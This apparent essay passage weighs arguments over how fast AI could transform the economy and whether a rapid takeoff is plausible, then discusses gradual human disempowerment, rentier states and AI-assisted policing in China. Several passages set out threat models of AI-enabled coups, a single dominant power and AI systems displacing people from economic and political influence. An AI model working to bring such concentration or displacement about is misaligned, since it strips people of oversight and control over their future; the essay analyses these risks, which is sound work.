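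These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, from January, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "key 'weak link'" in their results. That version attributed essentially all of the growth since 1950 to automation. In February, a summary of a talk by the two economists, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half. The general picture of fast-improving machines and slow-improving people is plausible without ChatGPT's estimates, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

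### Two simulated futures

The second half of the paper uses these measurements to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research and so more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. But ideas also get harder to find, at the rate Bloom and his colleagues estimated. Every time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep that stock growing at the same percentage rate.

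In one scenario, machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", every kind of machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. These are the figures from Jones's May slides, which are newer than the March version of the paper:

| Scenario | Year | Yearly growth | Income per person compared with steady 2% growth |
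|---|---|---|---|
| History continues | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| History continues | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| History continues | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Moore's Law everywhere | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| Moore's Law everywhere | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

If historical patterns continue, AI would add 15% to incomes by 2060, a welcome gain but far short of a singularity. The estimate for 2060 has been fairly stable, at 19% in January and 13% in March. In the fast scenario, the economy would be doubling in less than six years by 2040, and incomes in 2050 would be more than 23 times as high as on the old trend.

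What happens after that depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions:

- People must always do about 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.
- Machines take over every task at some point. Growth explodes, and income becomes infinite on a definite date. In the March version, this happens shortly before 2060 in the fast scenario.
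- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth rises slowly if history continues, and explodes in the fast scenario.

If historical trends continue, the three paths will look almost identical for the next 75 years, so economic statistics from the next few decades might not show whether an explosion is coming.

The simulation of the fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7% a year, but American income per person has grown at only about 2% a year since the rebound from the pandemic. Anyone who considers this scenario realistic therefore has to start it later. Starting it in 2026 would delay 13% growth from 2040 to 2046.

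Jones and Tonetti also derived a number, Φ, for the strength of the flywheel. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, which is the whole-economy counterpart of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In the March version, Φ is about 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 if history continues. The second figure is only slightly below 1, and it assumes that capital's share of income settles at about 36%. If that share stayed at its 2023 level of 42% and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 1.16, and growth would eventually explode even without any break from the past.

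So the paper gives weak support to the claim that growth can never explode, but much stronger support to the claim that any explosion would start slowly. Even at a Φ of 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but getting there would take well over a century because each further step requires removing another weak link.

### The next ten years

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made a much simpler estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20% of work tasks are open to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested cost savings of about 14.4% on such tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

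Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and, using others, estimated 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's inputs do look old, since they come from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which could draft a letter but could not work alone for hours. If all three inputs were twice as large, the gain would be eight times as large, about 5% over the decade. That is roughly half a point a year, which is significant but far from explosive growth.

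Recent productivity figures fit Gordon's view less well than Acemoglu's. Gordon's 2016 book forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until 2040. Growth was close to that in the late 2010s, but according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics it averaged roughly 2% a year from the end of 2019 through 2025. That is still well below the rates of the mid-twentieth century.

AI cannot explain the whole improvement, because part of it came before most firms had tried a chatbot. The pandemic also distorted the figures by driving many low-paid workers out of their jobs and later back in. Acemoglu's effect is too small for the data to confirm or refute yet, since productivity growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next. An effect as large as the one in the fast simulation should be visible by now, but it is not.

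### Could the weak links give way sooner?

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, accepts most of his framework but not his timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match typical human workers by about the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

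If that is right, the historical rate of automation is the wrong number to put into the model. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year because engineers had to build a new machine for almost every task. A system that can learn any job would take over many at once. But the prediction about robots rests mainly on AI's rapid progress at tasks people do on computers, and on the blogger's claim that this will carry over to physical work. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after the 2005 robot-car races.

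The blogger also claims, too strongly, that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Even if robots did all the work, energy or raw materials could still be hard to replace, as the blogger accepts. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land, which AI cannot create. But robots could build power stations faster than people do, so such limits might allow much more growth than a shortage of electricians would.

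Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model includes nothing specific to AI. In it, all ideas are of one kind, so a better algorithm cannot speed up AI research in particular. Innovation in the model also improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model. A company with enough chips can copy an AI system in minutes, so the supply of these workers could grow far faster than the human workforce.

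These criticisms are fair, though the one about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks. Companies have always aimed inventions at their most expensive tasks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects that effort. Coey was also responding to the January version of the paper, which didn't include the fast scenario. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

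One such model, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, covers the whole economy. It combines the feedback between research fields with a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, automating research can make these loops strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

That is a better answer to Bloom and his colleagues than to the weak-link argument, because an economy with many new ideas could still lack people to put them into practice. But Jones and Tonetti's own fast scenario includes both scarce ideas and weak links, and growth still explodes. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against explosive growth within a few years, but a weaker one against it by the middle of the century.

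Data and capital might also strengthen each other. Jones and Tonetti mention work by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) in which data drives automation. A company that runs a thousand driverless taxis collects recordings of rare situations, which help it improve the software. Better software makes more taxis profitable, and these collect more data. Few such recordings exist for jobs like plumbing or nursing, which is one reason machines do them badly. The first robots in those jobs could start the same process, but someone would have to buy and supervise them while they were still worse than people.

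Capital has its own feedback, because machines help produce the income that pays for more machines. In the formula for Φ, the effect of better machines depends on capital's share of income divided by labour's share. That ratio is about 0.6 when capital receives 36%, 1 at 50%, and 4 at 80%. The feedback is weak while people do most of the expensive work, and it strengthens quite suddenly when little of that work is left for them. This is why growth in these models can look ordinary for decades and then explode.

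### What ordinary growth would mean for power

Slow growth would make it harder for one country to overwhelm the others through economic size alone. If the leader's economy grew by 3% a year and a rival's by 2%, the leader would need about 70 years to double its size relative to the rival's. If the leader grew by 13% instead, it would need about seven years. A country with ordinary growth could not build robot armies and missile interceptors on the necessary scale in a few years without sacrificing much of what it otherwise produces.

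But a nation's output is a poor measure of its power to harm an enemy. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of one year's American output, and it transformed the military balance. Free and unlimited software would add only about 2% to national income, yet it might be able to break into a rival's power grid or a ministry's payroll. Jones himself thinks the harms of AI could arrive sooner than its benefits.

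The economists' models also describe economic output, not the abilities of AI systems. AI could surpass the best people at every intellectual task within a few years, as the first premise of the argument about global rule requires, even if a shortage of nurses and electricians kept growth at 3%. A coup would not need higher growth either, since the plotters would take over an existing army and treasury.

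The weak-link formula can help show which kinds of power would grow first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI could take over 95% of the work in a cyberattack but only 20% of the work of occupying a foreign city. At an elasticity of one half, perfect AI would make a government 20 times as good at cyberattacks but only 1.25 times as good at occupation. The government could seriously damage a distant country long before it could rule it, and people watching its growth statistics would get little warning of either.

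## Why do some technologists doubt a rapid takeoff, and how have their arguments fared?

Economists who expect ordinary growth can still accept that AI will soon surpass people at every intellectual task. Many technologists doubt that it will, or doubt that it could go far beyond people within a few years. Some of their arguments are more than a decade old, and AI has changed enough since then to test them.

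### How AI has progressed

One of the most useful tests comes from a sceptic, François Chollet, an AI researcher who helped found the ARC Prize Foundation. He designs puzzles that a machine cannot solve by recalling what it has read. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported at the launch in March 2026 that top models scored below 1%. The foundation's paper put the best score at 0.50%, while people could solve every game. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the new model scored 62.7%.

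METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its results range from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated three years later. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time closer to four months. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are no longer hard enough, so they can't show whether the trend has continued. A model that scores 16 hours still fails half the tasks of that length.

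The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that it had climbed steadily for two years, by about 14 points a year. If tripling the computing power used in training adds about 7 points, even this steady pace corresponds to a ninefold increase in computing power every year, or an equivalent improvement in methods. METR's November study, which included unreleased Anthropic models, suggests that the pace has recently picked up.

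Companies have taken up AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half would use it by about 2031.

### Must people understand a mind to build one?

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity by 2045 and had predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. They thought a "complexity brake" would prevent such rapid progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation.

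AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the reasoning, which starts like this:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, scientists would have to speed up enormously, and the complexity brake works against that.

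Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that understanding is unnecessary, but nobody has yet simulated a human brain. Instead of copying the brain, AI companies train large networks on vast amounts of text and other data, and the networks acquire abilities that their designers cannot explain in detail. So the idea that advanced AI must wait for brain science has fared badly. Allen could still be right that the singularity will not arrive by 2045, because that date is far off and no AI system yet matches people in every area.

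Not knowing why a model works might still slow the next stage, because researchers then have to improve it largely by trial and error, which uses up computing power. The newest version of the brake argument therefore concerns AI research rather than brains. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that progress keeps getting harder and estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

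Cunningham and his co-authors found a smaller gap. Their figures imply the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong, or nearly four times if Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help by a factor of two. Naam is usually optimistic about technology, and he admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also wrote before METR published its findings about Anthropic, which make the high end of his range harder to defend.

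### Does every exponential flatten?

The physicist Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve. It speeds up, passes a midpoint and levels off below a ceiling. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room that is left:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Exponential forecast compared with the true value | Growth still to come |
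|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 times | 100-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 times | 10-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times | 1.1-fold |

The second row explains one of Modis's boldest claims, that only about a tenfold increase remains after the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point at which exponential growth becomes dramatic. Modis reaches this conclusion by placing the knee roughly where an S-curve starts to fall visibly below an exponential.

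A forecast of world population went wrong in the way Modis describes. The philosopher David Thorstad recalls in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

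Modis also made testable predictions. If change were exponential, he wrote, 2025 would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. If it followed an S-curve, change was about to slow, and the baby-boom generation would see more of it in their lives than anyone before or after them. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the "cosmic" milestones expected under the exponential trend in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033.

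The year 2025 did not bring more upheaval than the twentieth century, with its two world wars, antibiotics and Moon landings, which is good evidence against the most extravagant version of Kurzweil's claim. But whether the earlier milestones are missing depends on who chooses them. Someone else might count the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s, which made today's chatbots possible. Modis also thinks the 2033 milestone could well be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, a forecast that many people who expect a singularity would accept.

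AI progress shows no sign yet of levelling off. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, whereas growth on an S-curve should slow after the midpoint. The computing time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. Gains from one method may level off while researchers move to another, so a limit on a single method is weak evidence of a limit on AI as a whole.

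The limit on AI progress could also be very high. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He wrote that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit will not save anyone from it. Modis is very probably right that AI progress will level off one day, but his argument gives no reason to think it will do so before AI surpasses people.

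### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad gives the fullest philosophical statement of these doubts. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will make AI systems thousands of times more intelligent than the average person.

Ordinary exponential growth is not enough for a rapid takeoff. As Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains, a bank account that earns 1% a year also grows exponentially. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that doubling every two years would still take 20 years. So anyone who predicts an explosion within months must explain why the growth rate itself would keep rising.

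He gives five reasons for doubt. An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and a single bottleneck can hold up everything else, as many economists argue. Physical limits also constrain progress, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

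Bostrom offered the most detailed answer to such doubts in *Superintelligence*, where he divided the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", meaning the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. In the example that Thorstad criticises, people supply a constant amount of effort, and the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence. The result depends almost entirely on whether the next gain gets easier or harder. In this table the system contributes as much as the people at the start, and progress begins at the same speed in every row:

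| As intelligence rises, each further unit takes | Intelligence after 18 months (start = 1) | Time until it has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| proportionally less effort (Bostrom's example) | infinite | just under 18 months |
| the same effort | 3 | about 13 years |
| proportionally more effort | 2.1 | about 2,100 years |

Bostrom supported his choice with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, each unit of progress must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and his colleagues found. Intelligence also did not double along with transistors. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. These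 objections to Bostrom's use of history are convincing, but they don't show that the last row is correct, and the table leaves out money and staff, which have both grown quickly.

Thorstad is equally critical of Chalmers, whose argument needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought Alan Turing was only slightly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

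His claim about computing power and intelligence has held up less well. He cited research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. He then invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure that had consistently improved exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. METR began publishing its task lengths a year later. These have grown exponentially, while scores on Epoch's index have risen linearly over the same period.

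The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. No scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument from linear gains, but it also makes "a thousand times more intelligent" nearly meaningless. Cunningham and his co-authors avoid the problem by asking how much a better model speeds up research, which companies can measure without deciding how intelligent the model is.

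One can also resist Thorstad by denying that so much growth is necessary. An AI system could far exceed the best people at nearly every intellectual task without being thousands of times as intelligent. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not one occurs. Steady progress might therefore produce superintelligence, but more slowly, which Thorstad notes would make a singleton harder to form.

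Thorstad has since turned to what people should worry about instead of a singularity. The notes to the *Into AI Safety* podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* list poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

### Can a mind improve on its own?

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet objected to the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow independently of its surroundings. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that a clever child raised in the jungle never becomes a scientist. He argued that most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions, and that it took a whole civilisation to make AI possible. On this view, a single AI system, like a single person, could not design something more intelligent than itself.

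Chollet's essay cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky, in an almost line-by-line reply, argued that the real world contains only the problems that have patterns. His example was a rule that estimates the chance of heads on the next coin flip by adding one to the number of heads seen so far and dividing by the total number of flips plus two. After four heads in a row, the estimate is 5/6. The rule does well with any biased coin and not much worse than guessing with a fair one. It is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person, who can also spot a repeating pattern, is more general again, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

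Chollet had also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what other designs could do. He argued that the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets did not show that nobody could reach the Moon. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

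AI's development since then has supported Chollet on this last point more than Yudkowsky might have expected. Companies first trained today's models on an enormous amount of human writing, as Chollet's emphasis on civilisation would suggest, rather than leaving them to teach themselves from nothing. But more recently, models have also learned by practising on tasks that a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

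In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says that AI helping to improve AI is "absolutely a real thing", but that it usually does not lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepted a weaker version of this, guessing that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might speed up only 50-fold. A takeoff at 50 times the normal pace would still be extremely rapid, so they disagree about how much bottlenecks slow progress.

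Events have not yet shown whether the doubters are right. Anthropic describes a shift from engineers writing all their own code to AI agents writing entire files, but people still direct the research. Nobody will know how much the other bottlenecks matter until the research proceeds without human direction.

Chollet's scepticism about particular methods has fared worse. At a conference in August 2024 he argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could not scale up to human-level general intelligence. According to the introduction to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed their apparent progress on some weak points to superficial, brittle fixes. He then built ARC-AGI-3 to be hard for them, and said at its launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence. The score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months,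 which counts as real progress by his own standard.

Still, the size of the jump depends partly on the test setup. The 62.7% comes from a standard "harness", the software that feeds the game to the model and handles its notes. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A gap that large suggests that what surrounds a model matters a great deal, and Chollet has been making a similar point since 2017. ARC Prize said in September that it was not claiming Astra was a general intelligence.

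### Is something essential missing?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current AI is not intelligent at all. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, in The Decoder, reports his May 2026 view that real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not stored knowledge. His company, AMI Labs, is working on a different kind of AI. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

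The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a related case for years. In the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that networks trained on examples would remain unreliable unless developers combined them with programs that follow explicit rules. Models have improved enormously since then, so any limit was much further off than his title suggested. But companies also gave their models calculators, search engines and the ability to write and run code, and Marcus regards these hybrids as evidence for his view. In September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence, as the newspaper Expansión reported.

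ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing LeCun's definition, since players get no instructions. A score of 62.7% is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models cannot solve new problems at all, but it does not refute the claim that they are missing something. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, thinks today's models still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

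Even some people who expect superintelligence soon agree. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 but says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 has solved famous open problems in mathematics but cannot do his video editor's job. He thinks narrow skill will be enough if it includes skill at AI research. Researchers can score many of their results numerically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game. If AI systems become very good at improving these scores, Patel expects them to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to find the missing abilities along the way.

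Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objects that choosing which numbers to improve is most of the work, because a model can get better at a badly chosen test without getting better at anything else. Patel replies that real advances tend to show up on many tests at once. For example, the design behind today's chatbots began as a way to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Patel's reply is fair about the past, but people recognised which advances were worth pursuing, and Wu doubts whether AI can do that.

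LeCun and Marcus could be right about the missing ingredient, but that would not be a reason to expect a slow takeoff. If progress depends on a new idea, it may stall for years and then speed up suddenly once someone finds it. The company that finds it might also get further ahead of its rivals than any company is today.

### Slow adoption, whatever AI can do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, mostly leave aside how capable AI will become. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that acts for itself.

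In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's economic effects to take decades, not months or years, because so many things have to go right between a better model and a changed economy. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months, but California's housing shortage is as bad as ever.

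Even people who already have a better tool may not use it. O'Reilly reports, citing Sam Altman, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were choosing the more capable "reasoning" models on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to this pattern.

Their prediction fits the adoption figures well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) called the way people take up generative AI boring. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is popular mainly because people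 would like it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence against the thesis.

However, one or two years of slow adoption cannot confirm a forecast about decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) themselves warned readers not to change their minds because a single new model had disappointed them. The same caution should apply when a new model does surprisingly well.

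Narayanan and Kapoor have maintained their doubts as models have improved. The essays they list in *At a glance* for the summer of 2026 include one arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and another reporting that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The second claim matters more for a takeoff, but better models could also overturn it sooner.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect gradual change in offices, hospitals and building sites, but a much weaker reason to expect it in AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day it is ready, without persuading customers or getting outside approval, and its staff are unusually keen to try it. A handful of companies could therefore go through a takeoff while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt AI. But to turn the resulting lead into power over other people, they would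 need armies, ministries or suppliers to use their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such institutions to move slowly.

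## Could a harmful global order arise without a rapid takeoff?

If AI research never speeds up on its own and economies keep growing at 2% or 3% a year, no company or country is likely to overwhelm all the others. But a harmful global order might still arise without anyone seizing power, if governments and companies gradually stop needing people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume that AI improves step by step and that no AI system plots against anyone. They think humanity could still permanently lose its influence over its own future, even if each system does what its owner asks.

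### How people could lose influence without a coup

The argument goes like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that ruins its people weakens itself.
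3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states fear falling behind their rivals.
4. As governments and companies need people less, they have less reason to look after them. People also lose some of their deliberate control, because those without wages have little to spend and strikers are easy to replace.
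5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying for looser rules, which then increase their profits.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and some may struggle to meet basic needs.

The argument depends most on the second step. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the protection people get from being needed is hard to notice because nobody has lived without it. They say that labour's share of American national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, however, show that capital's share has risen since 2000 at labour's expense. Most of that shift happened before AI could do much office work, but it shows that labour's share can drop noticeably within a generation.

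In a mild outcome, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems made most of the important decisions. This rule would be unaccountable, but whether it would do serious harm is debatable. In a severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but if it is roughly right, workers would feel most prosperous shortly before they lost their bargaining power and would have little reason to organise while they still could.

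### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue, and corporate income tax brings in about a tenth. Imagine a country that taxes both wages and profits at 30%. Its output triples as AI takes over most of the work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
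| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if half the workers strike for a year (wage tax only) | 30% | 5% |
| Extra revenue if better schooling raises wages by 10% | 6% | 1% |

The government is three times as rich, but it has much less to fear from strikes or to gain from schools. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would prefer another data centre to another university.

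Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, work and military service. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education about two generations before the countries became democracies.

The government could share its new wealth by paying everyone an income. That would solve poverty, but people who used to fund the state would now depend on it, and the state could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution would make people rely on their political influence instead of their economic role, and they would be losing that influence for other reasons as well.

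Most countries would not have large AI companies to tax, since American and Chinese firms control most of the world's AI computing power. If AI replaced workers in Portugal or Kenya and the profits went abroad, the government there would lose wage tax revenue and gain little in return. It might then have to rely on payments from whichever country hosted the companies.

### What happened in oil states

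Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of the well-known examples export oil. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in how he spends them. He can also buy the loyalty of the army and the richest families.

Statistical studies disagree about whether dependence on oil makes states less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that reliance on oil and minerals made them more autocratic in the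 long run. Many oil producers were already autocracies before they found oil.

These findings are compatible if oil money helps autocrats stay in power but rarely destroys an established democracy. Norway had long been a democracy when companies discovered its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is one. In Kuwait, where the ruling family was already dominant, the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. If AI profits work the same way, they would endanger people who already live under autocrats more than people in old democracies.

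AI could weaken citizens more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and clerks, and AI might eventually do much of that work too. But data centres, unlike oil fields, can be built elsewhere, so a company that fears a greedy ruler can put its next one in another country. A ruler who needs to keep such companies might therefore show restraint, though their owners would have more influence than ordinary citizens have.

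### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments also depend on people not to revolt. The best evidence on whether AI reduces that dependence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police forces and facial recognition. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

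The four economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a large city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Places with growing unrest might have bought more AI anyway, so the economists isolated the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunderstorms, on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. This raised the estimated effect to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

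Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police bought the most AI where they expected unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how much unrest rose when the weather made it more likely. The increase was smaller by about a quarter in prefectures whose police had a stock of AI one standard deviation larger, and by at least half where those police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by other government offices.

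These results are good evidence that the technology helped, but they are not conclusive. In the simplest version of the test, the one-quarter reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Local governments also chose how much AI to buy, so prefectures that bought more may have differed from the others in ways the economists could not measure. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

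Two other findings bear on the gradual argument. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The companies that won contracts after unrest also produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for shops and other commercial customers. Repression therefore helped to fund better AI, which could in turn make repression easier. This happened with the facial recognition of the 2010s, well before any system came close to general intelligence.

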